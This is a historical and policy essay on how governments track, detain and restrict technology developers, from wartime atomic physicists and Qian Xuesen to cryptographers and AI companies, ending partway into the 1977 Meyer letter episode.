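# How states track, detain and constrain the developers of powerful technology, from the atomic scientists to private AI projects

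## What states can do to a technology developer

Governments have courted, watched and sometimes locked up the builders of powerful technologies since at least the Second World War, when the state prized the physicists who could make an atomic bomb and its security officers worried about them. Later cases involve cryptographers, a gene-editing scientist and, in 2025 and 2026, the founders and staff of artificial intelligence companies. A developer here is a person or company that builds the technology. A state may want to keep the developer, prevent leaks or stop the work, and it often wants more than one of these at once.

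### Why individuals matter to a state

Much of the knowledge needed to build a new technology is never written down. Engineers remember which approaches failed and which instrument readings to distrust. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Early in a technology's life, few people have it, and they take it with them wherever they go. Police can't seize it as they would a centrifuge or a server, so a state that wants to control it has to act on the people who have it, by restricting their travel, employment or publications or, in the worst cases, by killing them.

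It is debatable how much the loss of one researcher would set back an AI laboratory. AI researchers change employers often and work in large teams, and many of their methods are public, so the delay may be weeks rather than years. But the leading companies no longer publish full accounts of how they train their best systems, and probably only a small group at each company understands the whole process.

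A state can also value someone for reasons that have little to do with technical knowledge. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, on 12 November 2026. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Defence officials had looked for a law they could use to press the board, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware in *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. Trump and Vice President Vance reportedly thought that only Huang could steady the financial markets.

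### What a frontier AI project needs

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well on a huge body of data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Analysts often measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training.

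Several US rules have used a training run of 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for the largest models. In practice chips reach perhaps 40% of their rated speed, so a single H100 would need 10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, to complete a run of that size. Thirty thousand H100s would need about three months. With servers and cooling, each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole site would draw around 42 megawatts.

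Besides chips and electricity, the project needs data, money and skilled people. A state can monitor and control some of these inputs better than others.

| Input | What a state can see | What a state can block |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales by a few large manufacturers, less clearly once resellers enter the chain | Exports, through licences |
| Electricity | Grid connections, substations, waste heat | Permits and grid access on its own territory |
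| Data | Very little, because copying text leaves few traces | Private or licensed collections, and not much else |
| Money | Bank transfers, share sales, company filings | Foreign purchases, and payments to people under sanctions |
| Skilled people | Employment, travel, publications | Travel, visas, some kinds of work |

Chips and power stations are large and physical, so they are easier to watch than the finished weights, which fit on a few hard drives and are the hardest to track. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. A state therefore has most of its leverage before and during training, and little once a copy of the weights has left the developer's premises.

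A covert AI project is one whose backers hide its existence or purpose from other states, regulators or the public. An intelligence service can search for such a project from outside by looking for the chips and electricity it uses. It can also use human intelligence, which is information obtained from people rather than from intercepted signals or images. This gives states a second reason to be interested in the staff, because even a well-hidden building has employees who know roughly what goes on inside.

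### Powers over a person

An exit ban is an official order that stops a named person from leaving a country, with or without a criminal charge. In China the main legal basis is Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 1 July 2013, according to research by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada. The article's fifth clause covers citizens who, in the judgement of departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, may endanger national security and interests. Human Rights Watch (2025) singles out this clause for its breadth. The rights group Safeguard Defenders counted 15 Chinese laws that permit exit bans, five of them new or amended since 2018, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). The State Council's Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, lists three further categories of grounds, according to DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation*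 (2026).

A state can also stop someone from leaving without an exit ban by holding their passport. Chinese authorities have long made senior officials hand in their passports for "safekeeping", and Human Rights Watch finds that the practice has spread to lower-level employees at schools, universities and hospitals. The United States has no general exit ban, but a judge can require a defendant to surrender a passport as a condition of bail, and the State Department can revoke a passport on national security grounds.

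States can go further and detain people without charge. China's Criminal Procedure Law allows "residential surveillance at a designated location", under which police can hold a suspect for up to six months outside the ordinary detention system. Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2018) report that it takes place in unofficial facilities, that it is used mainly on people suspected of terrorism, major bribery or endangering national security, and that police can refuse them a lawyer. Its official purpose is to provide a place to stay for suspects who have no fixed home, as well as for those in major security cases. In August 2018, ten United Nations experts and working groups wrote to the Chinese government to explain where the law fell short of international standards. ISHR's *United Nations documentation of Residential Surveillance at a Designated Location (RSDL)* (2023) summarises the exchange.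 Caixin Global (2024) reported that legal scholars in China have also called for the procedure's abolition because, they say, some officers use it to torture suspects into confessing.

An indictment is a formal criminal charge. In US federal cases, a grand jury issues one after finding probable cause, a much lower standard than conviction requires. Extradition is the handover of a suspect from one state to another, normally under a treaty and normally only for acts that both states treat as crimes. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and many countries refuse to hand over their own citizens. A US indictment of someone who lives in Beijing therefore mostly limits where that person can safely travel.

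### Powers over knowledge

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can issue a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose a patent application, when it believes that disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts until the government withdraws it (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Patent office figures tabulated in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that the government issued 45 new orders in 2020 and 356 in fiscal year 2024, and that 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Private inventors received 29 of the 61 new orders in 2021 but none of those in 2024. The recent rise comes chiefly from applications that the Navy and the Air Force sponsored for secrecy. Secrecy orders probably reach little of frontier AI, because they apply to patent applications and AI companies tend to protect their weights and training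 methods as trade secrets.

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Commerce Department runs most US controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the State Department runs those on weapons under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. An exporter of a controlled item needs a licence, which the responsible department can refuse. China passed its own Export Control Law in 2020 and keeps a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely.

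US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If an engineer from China on a work visa reads a controlled design in a California office, her employer has exported the design to China under this rule. Permanent residents are exempt. Technology developers that recruit worldwide may therefore need a licence for ordinary office conversations.

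### Powers over money and companies

Financial sanctions cut a person or organisation off from a country's financial system. In the United States, the president declares a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, and the Treasury then lists the people and organisations to be sanctioned, without needing a court's approval beforehand. Banks must freeze the property of those listed, and Americans may not do business with them.

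In a foreign investment security review, a government examines a purchase by a foreign buyer and can block or undo it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States conducts the US reviews and makes recommendations to the president. China has run a comparable review under rules that took effect in January 2021. The power to undo a completed sale matters most for founders, who may already have moved abroad and spent the money.

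A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, and it can exclude the supplier from defence work. The main statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a military system through its suppliers. Congress wrote it with foreign adversaries in mind, so the Pentagon drew much attention in 2026 when it designated Anthropic, an American AI company.

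The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private companies to serve national defence needs. Title I lets him require businesses to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, and Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Recent administrations have stretched the act towards AI. In January 2024 the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report their safety tests (Boak, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024). It did so under an executive order that Trump revoked a year later. The act came up again in the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the power to put government orders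 first includes the power to make a company build a different product.

Most of the Defense Production Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A clause in a spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date to 11 December. Trump signed that bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A separate bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the act to 2031 but limit the Title I priority power to declared emergencies and disasters. The statute on foreign investment review is formally part of the same act, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the few provisions with no expiry date.

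Covert action differs from all of these because the state hides its role. US law defines it as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government does not intend its part to be apparent. The law requires a written finding by the president and notice to Congress. Executive Order 12333 of 1981 forbids US government employees from taking part in assassination. Sabotage and cyberattacks remain options, and other states follow their own rules.

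### Four reasons why a developer drops out of sight

When a developer disappears, emails to them go unanswered, their web page vanishes, and they stop publishing papers. There are at least four quite different explanations, which all look much the same from outside.

A developer who disappears from public view may be in state custody. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018, spent the following weeks under guard. Others may be doing secret work for a state, as physicists did when they moved to Los Alamos in 1943 and gave a post-office box as their address. A developer may also be fleeing prosecution. Do Kwon, the South Korean developer of the TerraUSD cryptocurrency, was wanted for six months before police in Montenegro arrested him in March 2023. Some people choose to leave. Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, wrote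 to a fellow programmer in April 2011 that he had moved on to other things.

These explanations leave different traces, though the traces often appear late. Custody tends to end in a charge, a verdict or a reappearance, and when someone has fled, there is usually a warrant. Secret work and voluntary withdrawal may leave no trace for decades. Even the view that Nakamoto chose to disappear is inferred from a few messages, because nobody has established who he was. More than one explanation can also apply, as when a state detains a scientist and then puts him back to work. Silence alone is poor evidence for any of them, and it is usually sensible to withhold judgment in the first weeks.

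### How far the evidence reaches

Statutes, decrees and court files are the most reliable sources. They establish what a government ordered or alleged, but not necessarily what happened. An indictment, for example, contains the prosecution's account before the defence has answered it. A company's statement about its own treatment is first-hand, but the company has an interest in how others see the events.

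Reports from unnamed officials are much weaker evidence, as in the Nvidia affair. Three anonymous people told The Washington Post that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy had discussed the Defense Production Act as leverage to restore Huang. A Pentagon official, also anonymous, replied that the conversations "never happened". *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, a retelling by the minor outlet Attack of the Fanboy, gives both versions. The resignation and the reinstatement are facts, but an outsider cannot determine whether the act was discussed.

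Official counts show only part of how states use these powers. The US patent office discloses how many secrecy orders exist, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the government has not released its current criteria for imposing them, so the real scope of the system is unknown. In China, Safeguard Defenders found that cases mentioning exit bans in the Supreme Court's database increased eightfold between 2016 and 2020. This count misses any ban that never came before a court, and some of the rise may reflect fuller publication of judgments. Scholarship on Chinese exit control is scarce, as Song (2022) observes in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, so independent research does not fill the gap.

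A successful secret leaves no public record, so the known cases are a biased sample. Suppose that 20 hidden projects have existed, 15 of them careful and five careless, and that outsiders discover one of the careful ones and four of the careless ones. Because four of the five projects they know of are careless, the outsiders will naturally conclude that people who hide such projects are bad at it, even though three-quarters were good at it. Exit bans on individuals can also stay hidden. Many people learn of a ban only when they reach the border, according to Hong Kong Free Press, so a researcher who never tries to leave may be under one and never find out.

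## Atomic and rocket scientists, 1939 to 1955

Physicists began to hide nuclear research before any government asked them to. In January 1939 news spread that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split released two or more neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and the energy might be used in a power station or a bomb. States soon took over keeping the research secret. By the mid-1950s they had also hunted for foreign scientists, held some without charge and bargained over one.

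### Szilard's campaign to withhold papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. He took out a British patent on the idea and persuaded the government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard's British colleagues thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

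By mid-March 1939, teams in New York and Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré, did not, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and asked the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, to delay publishing the Columbia papers.

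Szilard's circle then tried to persuade other physicists to delay publication too. Authors would still send papers to journals, which would record the date to protect their claim to a discovery but hold off printing. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

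Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused to withhold publication. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, attributes this to a single letter that had already appeared in the Physical Review. Weart, who could use the French team's papers and recollections, found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed credit for discoveries to win money for nuclear power. He could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. A mistaken American news release had also given the impression that a Washington group had beaten him to the result. On 7 April the French sent the journal Nature their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). After it appeared, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments,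 and official research began in both countries.

When war broke out in September 1939, French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. On 6 February 1940 Szilard sent the Physical Review a paper on reactors (Szilard 1940) and asked its editor not to print it until he telegraphed. He also pressed the government's uranium committee to impose secrecy. In late April an admiral who attended one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

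Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a committee within the National Research Council to review papers on fission before publication. He made the proposal at a meeting in 1940, in April by Smyth's account and around the beginning of June by Weart's. Journal editors sent papers they were unsure about to Breit, who circulated them among a handful of colleagues, and the group told the editors whether to print them. Breit assured authors that he expected their papers to be published eventually, with the original dates. The arrangement was voluntary, and within weeks it had stopped nearly all American publication on fission.

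Breit's effort to have sensitive papers withheld came just too late to stop a letter that the Physical Review printed on 15 June 1940. In it, the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson described the first step by which neutrons turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which later fuelled the Nagasaki bomb. Louis Turner of Princeton had just agreed to withhold a paper predicting that the end product would be fissionable, but McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication, which helped Breit win support for withholding papers.

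Fermi's most valuable secret was his measurement, made with the graduate student Herbert Anderson, showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant that graphite could serve as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own measurement that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but its secrecy may have mattered less than that. Wilhelm Hanle, a German physicist, worked out in 1941 that impurities could explain the bad result, and the German army still preferred heavy water because it expected very pure graphite to cost too much.

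### What Flerov inferred from the silence

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, without being struck by a neutron. Flerov looked through American journals for responses to their discovery but found none. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, he saw that new American papers on nuclear physics had stopped altogether and concluded that there must be a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union start its own.

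He was right about the Americans, but the evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Most American physicists had gone into war work, much of it on radar, and Smyth notes that this soon cut the flow of papers to Breit's committee almost to nothing. Far fewer papers would have appeared even without a bomb project. TIME had also reported the "voluntary censorship" and the Physical Review's reduction from two issues a month to one, so an attentive reader abroad could have learned of the censorship there. The reason for it was harder to establish, and anyone who looks for gaps in what AI researchers publish faces the same difficulty.

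The timing also counts against Flerov's inference. Breit's committee imposed silence in mid-1940, when the United States had no substantial bomb programme. Smyth put all approved uranium projects together at about $300,000 by November 1941, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a budget of several million dollars. The United States decided to push ahead that December. American physicists had therefore kept quiet as a precaution for about eighteen months, and an observer who drew Flerov's conclusion in late 1940 would have been wrong.

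Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 20% chance that a secret programme exists, and that such a programme would produce silence 95% of the time. If war work and caution alone would produce the same silence 60% of the time, the analyst's estimate should rise only to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.48), or about 28%. If they would do so only 20% of the time, it should rise to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.16), or about 54%. The result depends mostly on how common silence would be without a programme, which a reader in wartime Russia couldn't measure. It did help Flerov that the missing subject had filled the journals two years before.

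*The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) adds that Flerov noticed the same gap in German journals and drew the same conclusion about Germany. German physicists did have a secret uranium project, but they never came close to building a bomb.

### How much the letter mattered

Soviet intelligence had known about the British project for about seven months when Flerov wrote to Stalin. In September 1941 a spy in London reported that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Moscow also obtained the MAUD Report, in which a British scientific committee judged a bomb feasible. Historians differ over who supplied this material. Holloway thinks the MAUD Report almost certainly came from John Cairncross, one of the "Cambridge Five" spies, while Shamberg credits the September message to another member, Donald Maclean.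 On 10 March 1942 the secret police prepared a letter to Stalin, signed by their chief, Lavrenti Beria, which summarised the British work and recommended that the state coordinate Soviet research.

Soviet physicists had made such proposals before without success. In February 1941, Maslov (1941) argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* that a chain reaction in uranium was possible, citing papers published mostly abroad. That April, the Radium Institute (1941) reviewed the related invention claims and replied that practical use was a more or less distant prospect. The physics changed little between that refusal and the 1942 decision to go ahead, but officials had new evidence that foreign governments took the idea seriously. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit the intelligence reports with awakening the Kremlin's interest.

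Flerov's letter still had some value, because the empty journals it described gave a separate source for checking the spies' reports. Beria suspected that the reports were a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. Britain could plant a false document on a spy far more easily than it could persuade hundreds of physicists in two countries to stop publishing. But there's no sign that Beria or Stalin used the journals as a check, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science, confirmed that he received one of Flerov's letters. During 1942 he and the physicist Abram Ioffe proposed a nuclear research centre.

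Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for the secret police, had also noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on uranium. By Shamberg's account, he asked his stations in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out which research centres were at work. Shamberg takes this from a book by Vladimir Chikov, a former KGB officer, and the KGB had reasons to claim credit. If the story is right, Kvasnikov had already put the silence to better use, because deciding where to send spies requires much less confidence than deciding whether to build a bomb.

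Shamberg seems right to judge that Flerov's letter was not decisive. An archivist credits the scientists and the spies together with bringing about the Soviet programme, in a note on a letter that Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of it, sent to Beria in 1944. The programme was small in any case. Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees in April 1944, 25 of them scientists, and Stalin ordered a crash effort only after Hiroshima.

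Beria never trusted the people he depended on. He let Kurchatov read the British reports but forbade him to share them with colleagues. According to The New York Review of Books, the authorities had a list of leading scientists to arrest if the Soviet bomb tests failed. When the tests succeeded, the same people received honours. The authorities spared Jewish physicists during the antisemitic campaign of Stalin's last months because the bomb programme needed them.

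### The Alsos Mission

The Americans also had to work out why German physicists had stopped publishing. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, and the German army had put Kurt Diebner, a nuclear physicist, in charge of uranium research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes how Diebner used the draft to recruit colleagues, including Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the most famous theorist left in Germany. In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, helped set up a unit called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and find out how far the German programme had got.

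Colonel Boris Pash, a security officer, commanded the Alsos Mission. He had earlier investigated Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer over his Communist contacts. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, led the scientific side. He knew many of the German scientists personally and had not worked on the bomb, so he could reveal little if the Germans captured him.

The mission searched for scientists first, because each could lead it to laboratories and other scientists. In Paris in August 1944, Joliot told its officers which Germans had used his laboratory during the occupation. The officers also collected university catalogues, letters and old addresses. They sent samples of Rhine water to Washington, where analysts tested it for radioactivity from any reactor upstream. A German company had removed a large stock of thorium, a radioactive metal with possible nuclear uses, from France.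 This looked very alarming until Goudsmit learned that the company hoped to sell thorium toothpaste after the war.

French troops took Strasbourg on 23 November 1944. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist close to Heisenberg, had held a chair at the German university there. He had left, but Pash's men found several of his colleagues at the hospital and a collection of papers in his office. Most were ordinary letters between physicists, with gossip, complaints about supplies and references to experiments. Goudsmit could tell from them that as late as mid-1944 the Germans were still at an early stage of reactor work and had no plant to separate the rare isotope uranium-235 for a bomb. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and wouldn't have one soon. The letterheads also gave the new addresses of Heisenberg's institute in Hechingen, a small town in south-west Germany.

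Some officials in Washington wondered whether the Germans had planted the papers, and the hunt continued. In April 1945 Alsos reached Hechingen ahead of the French army, which was due to occupy the area. Its men found an unfinished experimental reactor in a cellar cut into a cliff at nearby Haigerloch and dug up the uranium from a field. Pash caught Heisenberg in the Bavarian Alps in early May. By then the mission's main purpose had shifted from stopping a German bomb to keeping the scientists and the uranium away from the Soviet Union and, to some extent, France.

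The Soviet Union did much the same. Flerov went to Germany in 1945 with a Soviet mission, which soon found that the German project had not advanced far and that the British were holding ten of its leading scientists. Other German scientists went to the Soviet Union. *German role in developing Soviet nuclear program revealed in newly released documents* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, released questionnaires in January 2025 that six German scientists had filled out, among them the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz. The newspaper attributes the early success of the Soviet bomb largely to German experts and espionage. Holloway gives much more of the credit to Soviet scientists, who checked even the stolen design of the American plutonium bomb for themselves.

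### Farm Hall

The ten men were Heisenberg, Hahn, Diebner, Weizsäcker, Max von Laue, Walther Gerlach, Paul Harteck, Karl Wirtz, Erich Bagge and Horst Korsching. British intelligence held them without charge at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946. They had good food, newspapers and a piano, but they could not leave or, at first, write to their families. R. V. Jones, the British scientific intelligence chief who suggested the house, later claimed that he had wanted to protect them after hearing that an American general proposed to shoot them.

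He also had microphones put in the rooms. Diebner wondered aloud in the first days whether there were any, and Heisenberg laughed at the idea that the British would be so cunning. A small team of German speakers listened, recorded the passages they thought important onto reusable discs, and typed up English translations. The British government released the transcripts in 1992. Nearly all of the German originals are lost, so historians work from passages the eavesdroppers selected and translated.

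On the evening of 6 August the scientists learned of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it was a uranium bomb. Hahn, who had taken no part in weapons work, taunted the others as second-raters. Korsching said that the Americans had cooperated on an enormous scale and that this would have been impossible in Germany, where each group dismissed the others' work. The conversation leaves little doubt that the Germans had been far behind without knowing it.

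That night Heisenberg also tried to explain how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. A large explosion requires about 10^24 fissions, which is roughly 2^80, so the neutrons must double about 80 times. He assumed that a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions and changes direction each time. After 80 steps it is typically √80 × 6 ≈ 54 centimetres from its starting point, and he took this as the radius of the bomb. He put the weight at about a ton, though a uranium sphere of that size would weigh more than 12 tons. The reasoning is wrong because a neutron's descendants don't all have to stay inside for 80 generations. The chain reaction grows as long as each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission before neutrons escape. On 14 August Heisenberg gave the others a lecture with a much better theory, and his estimate fell to something on the order of tens of kilograms.

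Historians still disagree about what this shows. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who edited the transcripts, and the historian Paul Lawrence Rose took the first calculation as evidence that Heisenberg had never properly understood the bomb. Thomas Powers argued in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that Heisenberg understood it well enough and quietly held the project back. A German army report of February 1942, which estimated the necessary explosive at 10 to 100 kilograms, complicates both readings. Somebody in the project had a reasonable figure three years earlier, but it isn't clear that Heisenberg had worked it out or remembered it.

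It is just as hard to settle whether the German physicists held back on moral grounds. On the night they heard about Hiroshima, Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because, on principle, they didn't want to succeed. Hahn answered that he didn't believe this, and Laue later wrote that a convenient version of events had taken shape among his colleagues at Farm Hall. Heisenberg's remarks that night suggest a more ordinary explanation, that nobody in 1942 had dared to ask the government for a huge workforce to build something so uncertain. The historian Mark Walker has similarly argued that German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. This explanation fits the evidence best, because it doesn't require that anyone secretly sabotaged the project or that a physicist of Heisenberg's ability failed for years at a problem he later solved in a week.

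### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese scientist, was a member of another American mission that questioned German scientists in the spring of 1945. He had come to the United States on a scholarship in 1935, studied at MIT and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena. He held a security clearance for secret military research through most of the 1940s. With the temporary rank of colonel, he interviewed Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 rocket. The United States then brought von Braun to America to work on missiles. In 1949 Qian became head of a new jet propulsion centre at Caltech.

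On 6 June 1950 FBI agents visited Qian and accused him of belonging to a Communist Party group in Pasadena in 1938. He denied membership, though he had known several people in the group socially. The army withdrew his clearance. Much of his research depended on secret work, and he soon decided to return to China. In August he went to Washington to discuss his case with Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the navy. According to later recollections, which vary, Kimball said that Qian was worth several divisions and that he would rather shoot Qian than let him go. When Qian returned to Los Angeles, an immigration officer met him with an order forbidding him to leave the country.

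Customs officers seized about 1,800 pounds of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's books and papers, and newspapers reported that he had tried to smuggle out secrets. The government never charged him with espionage. Immigration officers arrested him on 7 September 1950 and held him for about two weeks at Terminal Island, in Los Angeles harbour, until friends raised bail of $15,000.

Immigration law required the government to expel foreigners who had been Communists, and in April 1951 the immigration service ordered Qian's deportation, relying largely on former police informers who had seen party membership records. Separate wartime rules allowed the government to stop foreigners from leaving if their departure might harm the country. It applied these conflicting rules at the same time, ordering Qian out and then postponing his deportation. In practice he was under an exit ban, as some Chinese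 AI researchers are today. More than a hundred other Chinese students and scientists in the United States were also ordered not to leave in these years.

For the next four years Qian had to stay within Los Angeles County and report to the immigration service every month, while the FBI watched him. He kept teaching at Caltech. With no access to secret projects, he turned to more theoretical subjects and in 1954 published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on automatic control. Officials hoped his knowledge of American rockets would go out of date, and to some extent it did, because missile technology advanced quickly in the early 1950s and he could no longer follow it from the inside.

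In June 1955 Qian smuggled out a letter asking the Chinese government for help, and it reached Premier Zhou Enlai. American and Chinese ambassadors met in Geneva on 1 August, just as China released eleven captured American airmen, and on 4 August the immigration service told Qian that he could leave. Chinese accounts present this as an exchange of the airmen for Qian. The timing supports them, although Washington had already lifted exit bans on dozens of Chinese students that spring. Qian sailed from Los Angeles with his family on 17 September.

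### Whether the United States created its own rival

In February 1956 Qian gave Chinese leaders a plan for an aerospace industry, and that October he became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the new missile research institute. Few of its recruits had seen a missile, and he taught them the basics himself. China launched its first copy of a Soviet missile in November 1960. In October 1966 it fired a missile of its own design with a live nuclear warhead, and in April 1970 it put a satellite into orbit.

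Many Americans concluded that their government had made a terrible mistake in driving Qian out. The United States had trained one of the best rocket scientists in the world and cleared him for its secrets, then turned on him over an allegation about his social life in the 1930s. It never showed that he had spied. Von Braun, a former SS officer, became an American citizen the same year Qian left. Kimball later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the country ever did, and Iris Chang's biography *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995) has made the story widely known.

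China may not have owed its missiles to Qian. Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to pursue nuclear weapons in January 1955, before Qian's release, and they would have needed a way to deliver them. Under an agreement of October 1957, the Soviet Union supplied complete R-2 missiles, drawings and advisers, and it did not withdraw the advisers until 1960. The four men whom the Chinese programme honours as its leading missile engineers had also studied abroad: Ren Xinmin at the University of Michigan, Tu Shou'e and Liang Shoupan at MIT, and Huang Weilu in London. Other scientists led the work on China's first atomic bomb, which was exploded in 1964.

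China would very probably have built missiles without Qian, but perhaps several years later. His judgement about what to build first and how to organise thousands of inexperienced people mattered more than his designs. The Soviet advisers could teach the Chinese to copy a missile, but after they left somebody had to decide what to build next. Keeping Qian in Los Angeles, however long, could not have made that kind of knowledge obsolete. His reputation also helped persuade leaders with little money that the effort was worth it.

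## Encryption and cryptocurrency developers, from Phil Zimmermann to Tornado Cash

Until the 1970s, governments employed nearly everyone who did serious work on codes. In the United States, most of them worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Then banks began to move money by computer and needed encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. University researchers took up the subject too. Unlike Szilard's circle, which had kept quiet about fission, most of them saw no reason to keep their work secret, and the government had to find out how far it could force them to.

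In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key safely. Diffie and Hellman proposed that each person have two related keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private one that decrypts it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this, now called RSA.

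RSA encryption is very hard to keep inside a country because it needs very little mathematics and can be explained in a paragraph. Suppose Alice multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the result, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to her private exponent, 7, and the remainder after dividing by 33 is 4 again. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the 7. But if the primes have a few hundred digits each, nobody knows how to split their product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

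### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that US arms export rules covered the subject and that many of the papers needed government approval first. Meyer signed as an IEEE member and gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

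The IEEE went ahead with the conference. Hellman's group presented its work at Cornell University on 10 October 1977, according to Stanford CIS. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers for them so that the universities would have to back the speakers if the government prosecuted, but the government took no action.

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in July 1977, at almost the same time that Meyer sent his letter. Inman denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The NSA's partly declassified internal history supports this, but it also shows that the agency had been looking for a way to stop cryptography from going public and that Meyer had been pressing colleagues to use the export rules. He probably had no orders, but the NSA was considering the same measure he used to threaten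 the IEEE.

Inman first tried to get a new law. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison for violators. But the White House and Congress were moving towards fewer restrictions on trade, and the NSA history describes the bill as dead on arrival.

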